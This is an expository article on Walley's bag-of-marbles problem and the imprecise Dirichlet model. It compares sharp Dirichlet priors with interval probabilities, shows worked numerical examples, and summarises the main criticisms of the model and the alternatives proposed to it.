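# Walley's Bag of Marbles and the Imprecise Dirichlet Model

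## The bag of marbles and the trouble with a single prior

The bag of marbles is a problem in the foundations of statistics about how probable an outcome is when the only evidence is a handful of earlier outcomes, or none. Walley (1996) posed it in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*. Someone has a closed bag of coloured marbles, whose contents are completely unknown, and is about to shake it and draw one marble. Walley asks, "What is the probability that I will draw a red marble?" He then asks about red again after six draws have produced blue, green, blue, blue, green, red.

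A Bayesian statistician ordinarily starts with a sharp prior, a single probability distribution that describes belief before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Walley held that no sharp prior is adequate for the bag of marbles. His 1996 paper instead proposes the imprecise Dirichlet model, which starts with a probability interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it as marbles are drawn.

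Walley, a statistician at the University of Western Australia, had already published *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* largely credits that book with making the term "imprecise probability" popular, and describes it as the most complete account of the theory until very recently. The book contains a version of the model for two outcomes, success and failure. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, relates that the 1996 paper extended it to any number of categories. The principles behind the model come from both works. Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999), in *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, attribute the demand that complete ignorance about an event should span the whole range from 0 to 1 to the book. They attribute two other demands to the paper, and no sharp prior meets both: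 a person without information should treat all categories alike, and conclusions from the data should not depend on how that person divides the categories.

### Chances and the Dirichlet distribution

Answering either question requires some link between the marbles already drawn and the next one, and the usual link is random sampling. Each colour has a fixed chance, meaning the unknown long-run proportion of draws that show that colour. The chances are exactly fixed if each marble goes back into the bag, and approximately fixed if the bag is very large. If there are K categories of outcome, their chances θ_1, …, θ_K add up to 1. Given the chances, the probability of Walley's six draws is θ_blue³ × θ_green² × θ_red, which depends on the count of each colour but not on the order of the draws. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Immediate prediction under exchangeability and representation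 insensitivity*, start instead from only the judgement that order is irrelevant, which statisticians call exchangeability.

Since nobody knows the chances, a Bayesian puts a probability distribution over them. The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has a mean vector t = (t_1, …, t_K), whose entries are positive and add up to 1, and a total strength s, which is greater than 0. Its density is proportional to

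θ_1^(s·t_1 − 1) × … × θ_K^(s·t_K − 1).

The entry t_k is the expected chance of category k, and s determines how concentrated the distribution is around its mean. With two categories, the Dirichlet distribution is the beta distribution.

Its great convenience is in updating. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data. Both are products of powers of the chances, so the exponents simply add. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, gives the result: a count of n_k in category k turns s·t_k into s·t_k + n_k, and the new distribution is again a Dirichlet. The probability that the next draw falls in category k is the expected chance of that category, which after n draws is

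(n_k + s·t_k)/(n + s).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency n_k/n, with weight n, and the prior guess t_k, with weight s. The prior therefore acts like s imaginary extra draws, divided among the categories in the proportions t.

Someone who knows nothing about the bag has no reason to favour one category over another, so each t_k is 1/K. Red may cover more than one category, if the list separates crimson from scarlet, for instance. Let A be the event of interest, k_A the number of categories that count as A, and n_A the number of draws that fell in them. The single-prior rule is then

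P(A on the next draw) = (n_A + s·k_A/K)/(n + s).

Before any draw, n and n_A are both 0 and the rule reduces to k_A/K, whatever the value of s.

### Three lists of colours

The uniform prior, or Bayes–Laplace prior, sets s = K. Every category starts with one imaginary draw, and every combination of chances has the same density. If the categories are red, blue, green and "any other colour", the probability of red starts at 1/4. The six draws add 1, 3, 2 and 0 to the imaginary draws, giving totals of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and the probability of red becomes 2/10, or 0.2.

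Someone interested only in red might list two categories, "red" and "not red". The starting probability of red is then 1/2, and the same six marbles lower it to (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.25. A third person, who separates crimson from scarlet and groups all other colors together, has three categories, two of them red. For that person the probability starts at 2/3 and falls to (1 + 2)/(6 + 3) = 0.333. The three people reach different probabilities even though they have seen the same marbles and know equally little about the bag.

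Statisticians have proposed other strengths for a prior meant to express ignorance. Bernard lists Jeffreys (1946), with half an imaginary draw per category (s = K/2), and Perks (1947), with s = 1 in total however many categories there are. A page of worked code on R-universe, a repository of software for the statistical language R, recomputes Walley's comparison of the answers. The column of probabilities before any draw follows from the rule.

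| Categories | Before any draw, all three priors | After six draws, Perks (s = 1) | After six draws, Jeffreys (s = K/2) | After six draws, Bayes–Laplace (s = K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, one of them red | 1/4 | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.200 |
| Two, one of them red | 1/2 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| Three, two of them red | 2/3 | 0.238 | 0.267 | 0.333 |

Longer lists of categories widen the spread. Under the Bayes–Laplace prior, a hundred categories with a single red one give 2/106 after the six draws, about 0.02. Ninety-nine shades of red and one "not red" give 100/106, about 0.94. Bernard points out that a long enough list can bring the answer as near to 0 or 1 as one likes, under this prior or Jeffreys's. Perks's prior does better because its total strength, s, stays at 1, so its answer after these six draws must lie between 1/7 and 2/7. Before the first draw, s drops out of the rule, and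 Perks's prior doesn't limit the answer in this way.

Jeffreys derived his prior from the sampling procedure, so the same draws can give different answers depending on when the drawer planned to stop. In Walley's sequence the only red marble comes on the sixth draw, which fits either a plan to draw six marbles or a plan to draw until a red one appears. With the categories "red" and "not red", the first plan gives 0.214, as in the table. For the second plan, Jeffreys's method adds no imaginary draws to red and half a draw to "not red", which lowers the answer to 1/6.5, or about 0.154.

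### Symmetry against representation invariance

One could reply that the answer ought to depend on the categories, and that the person should simply choose the right list. Walley's objection is that in this problem there may be no right list to choose. Before the first draw nobody knows which colours are possible, and blue and green earn a place only by turning up. Walley therefore proposed the principle of representation invariance: an inference should not change when someone splits or merges categories. (For probabilities before any data, the 1991 book has a separate name, the embedding principle, but the idea is the same.)

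Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, retell an example that Walley used to motivate the principle. The problem is to find the probability that the next marble is red or yellow after three draws. The Bayes–Laplace prior gives 0.4 if the draws are recorded as "1 red or yellow, 2 other", but 0.5 if the same three draws are recorded as "0 red, 1 yellow, 2 other", and 0.25 if they are recorded using five categories (red or yellow, blue, green, white and other).

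Coolen and Augustin, who also answer with intervals, do not accept that such answers must agree. They argue that once someone has recorded data in coarse categories, nobody can recover the finer detail, so different records may support different inferences. This seems right where the records contain different information. The argument is weaker for the bag, where one person has watched every draw and is only deciding how to tabulate them.

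Symmetry, the principle that a person without information should treat all categories alike, looks just as hard to give up. Yet no proper sharp prior can satisfy both principles. (A proper prior is one whose total probability is 1, so that it gives the first draw definite probabilities.)

1. With the list "red, not red", symmetry gives red a probability of 1/2.
2. Split "not red" into "blue" and "neither red nor blue", and symmetry gives red 1/3.
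3. Representation invariance requires the two answers to be equal, and they are not.

Nothing in those lines depends on the Dirichlet distribution, so a cleverer shape of prior will not help.

The two principles still conflict after marbles have been drawn. De Cooman and colleagues combine them into a requirement called representation insensitivity, under which merging categories or swapping their labels doesn't change the predictions. Suppose two colours, say yellow and white, haven't been drawn yet, and each has probability p. If white is merged with blue, yellow still has probability p. If white is merged with yellow instead, the merged category has probability 2p. The two shortened lists have the same counts and differ only in their labels, so the undrawn category must have the same probability in both. Hence 2p = p, so p = 0. A sharp probability can therefore satisfy both principles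 only if it treats every undrawn colour as impossible.

When asked about the bag, many people keep both principles by giving up precise probabilities. Smithson and colleagues asked Australian undergraduates for a lower and an upper probability that the first marble would be red and, as a separate task, that it would be blue or yellow. For red, 59 of 99 answered 0 and 1. For blue or yellow, 63 of 95 did so. Of the 95 who gave valid answers to both tasks, 58 gave the same pair each time. A precise prior that treats single colours alike would make "blue or yellow" twice as probable as red. However, because the experiment asked for two bounds, it is weak evidence that people would give an interval unprompted.

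### Haldane's way out

Haldane's prior, which Bernard dates to 1948, gives probabilities that do not depend on the choice of categories. It is the limiting case s = 0, with no imaginary draws, so the rule becomes n_A/n, the observed frequency. The probability of red after Walley's six draws is then 1/6 whichever list of categories is used. Of the usual priors Bernard checks, only Haldane's satisfies representation invariance.

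Haldane's prior manages this by being improper. Its density is proportional to 1/(θ_1 × … × θ_K), which has an infinite integral. Before the first draw the rule gives 0/0, so it can't be used to answer Walley's first question. Its predictions after one draw are worse. If the first marble is red, the probability that the next is red is 1, and anyone who accepted that would bet on red at any odds. In Walley's sequence the first marble is blue, so someone using Haldane's prior would be certain that the second is blue too, but it is green. Even after all six draws, yellow has probability 0.

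Bernard calls the prior "too data-glued". It is also strictly incoherent because it is improper, but Bernard notes that Walley's 1991 book shows how to extend it to a coherent model. The overconfidence is the more serious fault, since no technical repair removes it while the rule remains n_A/n. That rule gives a sensible answer of 1/6 for red after six draws, but it also gives unreasonable certainty after one draw.

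### The same number for ignorance and knowledge

Walley had a further objection to precise probabilities, which applies even if everyone agrees on the categories. Suppose the categories are "red" and "not red", and use any of the symmetric priors with s above 0. Before any draw, the probability of red is 1/2. After 200 draws, 100 of them red, it is (100 + s/2)/(200 + s), which is also 1/2. The probability that the next marble is red therefore doesn't show whether we know nothing about the bag or a good deal.

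A Bayesian can fairly answer that the evidence changes the full distribution over the chance of red. Under the uniform prior, the standard deviation of that chance falls from about 0.29 before the draws to about 0.035 after them. One more red marble would raise the probability of red on the next draw from 1/2 to 2/3 in the first case, but only to 102/203, or about 0.502, in the second. Walley's complaint concerns the probability of red on the next draw, which sets the odds for a bet on it and is 1/2 both before and after the draws.

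De Cooman and Miranda (2006) make the point by comparing knowing nothing about a coin with knowing that both the coin and the way of tossing it are completely symmetrical. They echo a remark in Walley's 1991 book that "symmetry of evidence" is not the same as "evidence of symmetry", and argue that Bayesian belief models cannot capture the difference. A symmetric sharp prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 in either case.

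## How the imprecise Dirichlet model learns from draws

The imprecise Dirichlet model starts with the set of all Dirichlet distributions that have a fixed strength s, so the mean vector t ranges over all lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Bayes' rule then updates each distribution in the set separately. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) defines the lower and upper probabilities of an event as the smallest and largest values that these distributions give it, or the limits those values approach.

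Before any draw, a member gives red the probability t_red. Since t_red can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, the lower probability of red is 0 and the upper probability is 1. The same bounds hold for "red or blue" and any other event that covers some but not all of the categories. The model therefore starts out vacuous about the colour of the next marble, but not about every event. For example, a member gives the event that exactly one of the first two marbles is red the probability 2·t_red·(1 − t_red)·s/(s + 1), which is at most 1/4 if s = 1, or 1/3 if s = 2. This is why the model is said to have a near-vacuous prior, or prior near-ignorance.

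Many priors in the set, such as one with t_red = 0.999, express opinions that nobody would hold about an unknown bag. Robust Bayesians, who also work with sets of priors, regard each member as plausible. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, does not assume this about the sets he uses and is concerned instead with how the bounds behave.

### From the prior set to an interval

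After n draws, n_j of them in category j, a member with mean vector t gives category j the probability (n_j + s·t_j)/(n + s) on the next draw. Only t_j differs from member to member. Letting it approach 0, and then 1, gives the two ends:

- lower probability: n_j/(n + s)
- upper probability: (n_j + s)/(n + s)

All s imaginary draws fall outside category j at the lower end of the interval and inside it at the upper end. The observed frequency n_j/n always lies between the two ends, which both approach it as the draws accumulate.

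After n draws, the width of the interval is s/(n + s) for every category, regardless of which colours were drawn. Bernard reads s as the number of draws needed to halve the initial width of 1. The width falls to 0.1 after 9s draws and to 0.01 after 99s draws.

Walley interprets the lower and upper probabilities as betting rates. For a ticket that pays $1 if the next marble is red, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person will buy it, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell it. Martin (2022) explains in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* that the person does neither at prices in between. If the two prices are equal, this becomes the older betting interpretation of a sharp probability. Before any marbles are drawn, the person will pay nothing for the ticket and won't sell it for less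 than $1. The prices are also coherent, so no combination of bets at these rates can guarantee a loss. Bernard traces this to a theorem about sets of ordinary Bayesian models in Walley's 1991 book.

The imprecise Dirichlet model addresses Walley's complaint that a sharp probability of 1/2 can stand for ignorance or for knowledge. With s = 2, the interval for red runs from 0 to 1 before any draw, and from 0.495 to 0.505 after 200 draws of which 100 were red, so the betting prices differ in the two situations.

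### The bag, draw by draw

The formulas give these intervals for red as Walley's six marbles come out.

| Marble drawn | Red on the next draw, s = 1 | Red on the next draw, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Blue | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.667 |
| Green | 0 to 0.333 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Blue | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Blue | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.333 |
| Green | 0 to 0.167 | 0 to 0.286 |
| Red | 0.143 to 0.286 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

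The last row gives Walley's answers to his second question, and Lee recomputes them in the worked code on R-universe. The lower probability stays at 0 until a red marble appears. Both ends of the interval then move up, so the new interval, though narrower, does not lie inside the old one.

The model also avoids the false certainty of Haldane's prior. With s = 2, the probability of drawing another blue marble after the first is between 1/3 and 1, and after all six draws the probability of drawing yellow is between 0 and 0.25.

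One colour is more probable than another under every member of the set when it leads by at least s draws. Blue has 3 draws and red has 1. With s = 2, a member gives blue a higher probability than red if 3 + 2·t_blue is greater than 1 + 2·t_red. This always holds, because t_red cannot exceed t_blue by as much as 1. Green leads red by only one draw, so some members give green the higher probability and others give red.

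The updated set also gives bounds on the probability of hypotheses about the bag's contents, such as that the chance of red is at least 1/2. With s = 2, the probability of this hypothesis ranges from 1/128 (0.008), when neither imaginary draw is red, to 29/128 (0.227), when both are. Before the first draw, it ranged from 0 to 1.

### Merging two colours

Suppose one person lists blue, green, red and "any other colour", while another merges the first two into "blue or green". The model gives both the same interval for red because the Dirichlet distribution has a pooling property. Merging two categories produces another Dirichlet distribution, with their entries in t added together and s unchanged. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015) prove this property in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities* by reducing it to a version of the binomial theorem that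 replaces powers with rising products such as a(a + 1)(a + 2).

Merging blue and green therefore turns each member of the long list's prior set into a member of the short list's set. Every member of the short list's set can be produced this way, because its entry for "blue or green" can always be split into a blue part and a green part. The merged set is therefore identical to the short list's set, and the two remain identical after updating because the blue and green counts add in the same way as the entries. Any event that can be described with either list has the same lower and upper probability under both. Symmetry also holds, because swapping two labels only rearranges the members of the set.

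A sharp prior fails here because it must fix one split of the imaginary draws, while the model's set of priors includes every split. In Walley's example, one of three draws is red or yellow. With s = 2, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to 0.6 that the next draw will be red or yellow, however someone records the draws.

The argument that drove a sharp probability for an undrawn colour down to 0 no longer works either. After Walley's six draws, with s = 2, yellow and white each have an upper probability of 0.25, and so does "yellow or white". Upper probabilities don't have to be additive, because any distribution in the model's set that gives yellow nearly 0.25 gives white nearly 0.

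*Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* (de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur, 2007) gives the fullest early account of how much of this follows from the principles and how much was Walley's choice. It considers every coherent way of predicting the next draw that satisfies representation insensitivity and ignores the order of the draws. All of them must start with the interval from 0 to 1. After that, the lower probability of an event can depend only on the number of draws and how many of them showed the event, and it stays at 0 until the event has occurred.

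The principles do not determine how fast a person should learn. Someone who always answers "0 to 1" satisfies them. So does someone who answers "0 to 1" before the first draw and then quotes the observed frequencies, as Haldane's rule does. De Cooman and colleagues proved that this second way is the only one that satisfies the principles and gives sharp predictions after the first draw. Walley's model mixes the two, with weight n/(n + s) on the observed frequencies and s/(n + s) on "0 to 1". De Cooman and colleagues conclude that a person has to add some "leap of faith" to the principles to learn anything.

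One reason to choose Walley's weights is a property that Bernard named specificity. Suppose someone glimpses the next marble and can tell only that it is red or green. The three blue draws then become irrelevant, and the remaining one red and two green draws give red a probability between 1/5 and 3/5 with s = 2. Among mixtures that put some weight on the frequencies from the first draw onward, only those with Walley's weights have this property. De Cooman and colleagues later found infinitely many systems, including some outside this family, that satisfy both representation insensitivity and specificity, which disproved a conjecture that Walley's was the only one. They needed a third, more technical principle to single out Walley's predictions for the next draw, which are the most cautious that satisfy all three principles.

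### Why the set leaves out most priors

The imprecise Dirichlet model keeps only the Dirichlet distributions with one strength, even though a person who knows nothing about the bag has no grounds for excluding any prior. If the model included every prior, draws could never narrow its range of probabilities, because however many marbles came out, some prior would be so strong that they barely changed it.

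The formulas show this happening as s grows. With s = 1,000,000, Walley's six draws leave the interval for red at 0.000001 to 0.999995. As s increases without limit, the ends go to 0 and 1 for any fixed set of data, however large. This is belief inertia, which has its own philosophical literature. Bernard notes that mixtures of Dirichlet distributions can approximate any prior, and identifies the limit with the set of all priors. Letting s shrink to 0 brings back Haldane's rule. Fixing s between these extremes limits how much weight any prior in the set can have against the data.

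### The case for a strength of 1 or 2

Much of the evidence about s comes from problems with two categories. Piatti and colleagues call this version of the model by its usual name, the imprecise beta model. Bernard describes the form in Walley's 1991 book as letting both s and t vary between chosen limits, so someone with partial knowledge could, for example, restrict the expected chance of success to between 0.4 and 0.6. To represent ignorance, t varies from 0 to 1 while s stays fixed. By representation invariance, the categories "red" and "not red" then give the same interval for red as any longer list of categories.

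Walley (1996) also applied the two-category version to trials of two treatments for heart and lung failure in newborn babies, asking which treatment was better and when to stop randomising. In the data Lee uses to recompute the example, 6 of 10 babies survived on conventional treatment and 9 of 9 on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. With s = 2, the next baby's probability of survival is between 0.5 and 0.67 on conventional treatment and between 0.82 and 1 on ECMO.

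Walley suggested s = 1 and s = 2. One argument for these values is that the interval should contain the answers of the usual objective priors, since a cautious method shouldn't exclude an answer that a reasonable colleague would give. Any s above 0 covers Haldane's prior, and s = 1 covers Perks's. With two categories, s = 1 also covers Jeffreys's prior and s = 2 covers the uniform prior. Covering these last two requires a larger s as the number of categories, K, grows: at least K/2 for Jeffreys's prior and at least K for the uniform prior. Bernard is willing to leave them out because their answers become unreasonable when K is large.

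Another argument comes from frequentist statistics. A frequentist confidence limit needs no prior, because its guarantee concerns how often the procedure succeeds in repeated use. In 1964 Thatcher compared confidence limits for the number of future successes with Bayesian limits. The upper limits agree only if the prior consists of one imaginary success and no failures, and the lower limits only if it consists of one imaginary failure and no successes. No single prior can match both, and Thatcher suggested allowing more than one. Bernard points out that Thatcher's two priors are the extremes of the model with s = 1.

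Walley extended the match to hypothesis tests. For the hypothesis that the chance of red is at least 1/2, the model with s = 1 gives a probability between 1/64 (0.016) and 7/64 (0.109) after the six draws. The upper end equals the usual p-value, the probability of seeing at most one red marble in six draws if the chance of red were exactly 1/2. If the drawer had planned to continue until a red marble appeared, the p-value would be 1/32 (0.031), which is still below the upper end. Walley proved that the upper end is at least as large as the p-value under every "monotone" stopping rule, meaning one under which extra successes or failures never turn a stopping point into a point for continuing. (A plan to stop once successes and failures differ by some fixed number is not monotone.) The model's answer does not depend on the stopping plan, yet it keeps a frequentist guarantee under both plans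 for the bag. The 95% interval for the chance of red, 0.0042 to 0.641, is also the standard confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

This is good evidence against going below 1, at least with two categories. Bernard argues separately for s = 2 when there are many categories. Suppose the categories are numerical values and the question is about their long-run average. A uniform prior over that average corresponds to one imaginary draw at the lowest value and one at the highest, with almost nothing in between, so covering that prior requires s = 2. None of these arguments gives an upper limit for s. The only reason to keep s small is that a larger s gives weaker conclusions, and Bernard lists finding a principle that would fix an upper limit as an open question.

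### When a large sample does not help

Bayesians often say that the choice of prior ceases to matter once the sample is large. For the next draw this is true of the model, whose interval must narrow at the rate s/(n + s). Bernard argues that as a general claim it is false, with an example of 100 draws and no successes. The question is whether the chance of success is at most 0.001. With s = 1, one extreme puts the imaginary draw on failure and gives this hypothesis a probability of 1. The other puts it on success and gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.095. (Bernard's slides print the interval as 0 to 0.905, which has the right width but the wrong ends.)

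So after a hundred draws, the probability of the hypothesis can be anywhere from 0.095 to 1, although the probability of success on the next draw is below 0.01. Sharp priors produce a similarly wide range. The uniform prior gives the hypothesis a probability of about 0.10, Jeffreys's and Perks's priors both give about 0.35, and Haldane's gives 1.

The width of the interval, 0.905, is the probability of seeing no successes in 100 draws if the chance of success were exactly 0.001. That result would be just as unsurprising if the chance were somewhat higher or lower, so the data can hardly show whether the chance is above or below 0.001. Bernard finds a similarly wide interval in a table of 115 observations classified by two yes-or-no traits, with counts of 0, 4, 4 and 107. With s = 1, the probability that the traits are negatively associated runs from 0 to 0.866, and the four objective priors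 give 0, 0.350, 0.571 and 0.802.

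## Bayesian objections to the model's answers

The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published Walley's 1996 paper together with comments from other statisticians. Coolen and Augustin list four complaints from that discussion:

- The model gives a surprisingly high probability that the second marble will match the first.
- Its answer for a colour depends only on that colour's count and the number of draws.
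- It gives the same interval to a named colour that has not appeared as to "any new colour".
- That interval ignores how many colours have appeared so far.

According to Coolen and Augustin, Walley had also mentioned some of these problems and agreed that they were disadvantages. They add that several discussants found the model not cautious enough about certain events. This criticism is unexpected because the model starts with a probability interval of 0 to 1.

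### The first two marbles

Suppose the first marble is red. The lower probability that the second is also red is then 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 with s = 1 and 1/3 with s = 2. The same would be true of any other first colour, so the model must favour a match to that extent before anyone has drawn a marble. The prior probability of a match follows from the updating formula:

1. A member of the prior set with mean vector t gives the first marble colour k with probability t_k.
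2. If the first marble has colour k, the member gives the second marble the same colour with probability (1 + s·t_k)/(1 + s).
3. Multiplying the two and adding over all the colours gives P(match) = (1 + s·(t_1² + … + t_K²))/(1 + s).

The squares are positive, so every member gives a match a probability above 1/(1 + s). With K categories the squares add up to at least 1/K, so the lower probability of a match is (1 + s/K)/(1 + s). With four categories, that is 0.625 for s = 1 and 0.5 for s = 2. The lower probability falls towards 1/(1 + s) as K grows.

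With s = 1, the model gives a lower probability of 0.5 that the first two marbles match, so a person who knows nothing about the bag will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they do. That is a firm opinion for someone with no information. If the bag holds ten colours in equal numbers, the ticket is worth about 10 cents. A uniform prior on a list of a hundred colours gives a match a probability of 2/101, or about 0.02, far below Walley's lower bound.

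The opinion is even firmer about longer runs. With s = 1, the model gives a probability of at least 1/6 that the first six marbles all have the same colour, and at most 1/720 that they all have different colours. The second figure is the product of the upper probabilities of a new colour at each draw after the first, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6. With s = 2, the bounds are 1/21 and 4/315, or about 0.048 and 0.013.

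Bernard quotes Walley as using Dirichlet distributions partly because mixtures of them can approximate a wide range of priors, but this does not answer the objection. A mixture of Dirichlet distributions with the same s averages their probabilities of a match, so its own probability of a match also stays above 1/(1 + s). The approximation needs distributions with much larger values of s, which the model leaves out.

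A better defence is that any method that learns from the first marble faces the same problem. If a coherent method gives a repeat of the first colour a lower probability of at least p, whatever that colour is, it must also give a match a lower probability of at least p before the first draw. Only a method that keeps the lower probability of a repeat at 0 can avoid this. The size of p is still open to dispute, but making it small makes later predictions less precise. Lowering it to 1/10 takes s = 9, and after Walley's six draws red would then have a lower probability of 0.067 and an upper probability of 0.667.

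### A colour that has not appeared

After six draws, the model's probability that the next marble will have a new colour ranges from 0 to s/(6 + s), or from 0 to 0.25 when s = 2. The interval is the same whether the six marbles were all blue or all different colours, although most people would expect another new colour only in the second case.

The model gives the same answer for both sets of draws because it satisfies representation invariance, which Walley regarded as its main advantage. If all the colours seen so far are merged into one category, "already seen", both sets become "6 already seen, 0 new", and the principle requires the same answer for both. Anyone who wants the number of colours to matter has to give up the principle, at least for this kind of event. A defender could reply that the principle is less attractive for "a colour not seen so far", whose meaning changes with the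 draws, than for events such as "red", whose meaning is fixed in advance. But the model applies the same rule to both kinds of event.

The usual sharp priors do worse. Under the uniform prior with ten listed colours, the probability of a new colour is 9/16 after six blue marbles but only 4/16 after six marbles of different colours, because fewer listed colours remain unseen. So this complaint counts against the imprecise Dirichlet model but does not support the priors that model was meant to replace.

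### The sharp number that remains

Walley refused to choose a single mean vector t for an unknown bag, yet the model requires a single value of s. A Bayesian can fairly ask why a precise choice is acceptable for s but not for t. The choice of s also affects bets. Suppose that after Walley's six draws, someone offers 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next marble is red. A person using s = 1 sells the ticket because the upper probability of red is 0.286, while a person using s = 2 refuses because it is 0.375.

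The usual argument for setting s to 1 or 2 is largely that the results agree with those of other methods, but these values can be too small in practice. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) applies a version of the model to machinery with four redundant components, where the danger is that several fail together. Of the 36 failures recorded in its example, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. Before seeing these data, the analyst expected 1.5% of failures to involve three components.

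With s = 2, observing 36 failures, none of them a three-component failure, cuts the expected share of such failures by a factor of 19, from 0.015 to about 0.0008. Yet if the true share were 0.015, 36 failures would include no such case about 58% of the time. Troffaes and colleagues concluded that the model with s = 2 learns too fast from zero counts.

To fix this, they let s range between two values, as Walley had suggested for cases with prior information. They chose 10 as the upper value by asking how many one-component failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, and 1 as the lower value by asking how many multiple failures it would take to halve the lower probability of a one-component failure. With this range, the upper expectation for three-component failures after the 36 records is 0.0033, about four times the figure with s = 2.

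Using a range of values for s also helps when the data conflict with the prior information. Suppose someone expects the chance of red to be between 0.4 and 0.6, then draws one red marble in six. With s fixed at 2, the probability of red on the next draw is between 0.225 and 0.275. With s between 1 and 10, it is between 0.2 and 0.44. The wider interval reflects the conflict between the prior expectation and the draws.

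The remedy helps a person with no prior information much less. If t is unrestricted, the interval for a larger s contains the interval for any smaller s, so letting s range from 1 to 10 gives the same answer as setting s = 10. For red after Walley's six draws, that answer is 0.0625 to 0.6875. The person still has to make one sharp judgement in choosing the top of the range.

### Observed frequencies with a margin

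In the slides for their 2005 talk, Coolen and Augustin credit the statisticians Seidenfeld and Wasserman, in the 1996 discussion, with another way to read the model's answers. Write ε for s/(n + s). The probability that a member gives to category j on the next draw is then

(n_j + s·t_j)/(n + s) = (1 − ε)·(n_j/n) + ε·t_j.

The model mixes the observed frequencies with t, which has weight ε and can be any distribution over the categories. Robust statisticians call this ε-contamination.

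On this reading, the prior set seems to contribute very little. Anyone could get the same interval for the next draw by quoting the observed frequency with a margin, without Bayes' rule or a Dirichlet distribution. The reading also explains the surprisingly high probability of a match. After one red marble, the observed frequency of red is 1, and the model gives that frequency a weight of 1/(1 + s). Haldane's rule gives it all the weight, so the model keeps part of that rule's overconfidence.

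However, the algebra does not determine how large the margin should be after each draw. The set of Dirichlet priors fixes the margin for every n and guarantees that the resulting bets are consistent with one another over a series of draws. For instance, after Walley's six draws, with s = 2, the lower probability that the next two marbles are both red is 1/8 × 2/9, or about 0.028. Squaring the lower probability for one draw gives 1/64, or about 0.016, which is too low because it ignores what would be learned from the first of the two marbles. The set also gives probabilities to hypotheses about the chances themselves, which a single contaminated frequency cannot provide.

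### Coolen and Augustin's probability wheel

Walley ended the 1996 paper by challenging other researchers to try their own methods and report the numbers. Coolen and Augustin responded with a method that uses no prior. They imagine a wheel of fortune on which each colour has a single segment of unknown size and position. The n draws are n lines that cut the wheel into n slices, and the next draw is equally likely to land in each slice.

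Because each colour has only one segment, lines of the same colour lie side by side. A slice between two blue lines must be blue, while a slice between a blue line and a green line might be blue, green or an unseen colour. A colour's lower probability is the share of slices that must belong to it, and its upper probability is the share that could.

In Walley's example, the single red line has a slice on each side, and neither slice has to be red, so the probability of red is between 0 and 2/6. Blue, with three lines, gets 2/6 to 4/6, and green gets 1/6 to 3/6. A colour's lower probability stays at 0 until the colour has appeared twice, so this method avoids the objection about matching marbles. Coolen and Augustin argue that a single sighting is weak evidence that a colour can appear again, unless one assumes something about how many colours there are.

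They expect people who find their answers counterintuitive to mostly find them too cautious, but this depends on the data. After three marbles, all red, their lower probability for another red is 2/3, while Walley's model with s = 2 gives 3/5. Their method is also less cautious than Walley's at s = 2 after any longer run of a single colour. Without the assumption that each colour has one segment, it would always give the interval from 0 to 1.

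The alternative to Walley's model gives up representation invariance, so its answers depend on how the outcomes are categorised. Suppose four draws produce yellow, blue, white and red, and we want the probability that the next marble will be red or yellow. The alternative gives 0 to 1 if the record lists four separate colours, but 1/4 to 3/4 if it lists "2 red or yellow, 2 other". Walley's model with s = 2 gives 1/3 to 2/3 for both records.

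Coolen and Augustin replace the principle with two weaker ones. Intervals based on different records must overlap, and a finer record must give an interval at least as wide as a coarser one does. Someone who watched all four draws could write down either record, and would learn something or nothing depending on the choice. In its 2005 form, the method also predicts only one draw ahead, and Coolen and Augustin accept that Walley's model handles a wider range of questions and incorporates prior information more easily.

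### Letting the draws choose s

A Bayesian can let the number of colours observed affect predictions while keeping a single prior. A hierarchical prior does this with a probability distribution over s and a Dirichlet distribution for each value of s. If many colours turn up, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards large values of s, which make new colours more probable.

Suppose that s = 1 and s = 10 have equal weight, and that there are very many colours, each with the same tiny share of t. Drawing six different colours is then about 200 times as probable under s = 10 as under s = 1, while drawing six marbles of one colour is about 500 times as probable under s = 1 as under s = 10. The table compares the resulting probabilities that the seventh marble has a new colour.

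| First six marbles | Walley's model, s = 2 | Coolen and Augustin | Hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one colour | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Walley's draws (three colours) | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Six different colours | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 0.62 |

The hierarchical prior behaves as most people would want here, and it doesn't require choosing one value of s in advance. But it does not resolve Walley's first question, because the starting probability of red still depends on the list of colours.

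### One universal prior

*Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Hutter 2009) repeats the claim that no proper sharp prior can satisfy both symmetry and representation invariance, but a footnote cites an earlier paper for a Bayesian reconciliation of the two. That paper, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter 2007), builds on a prior that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences of any kind.

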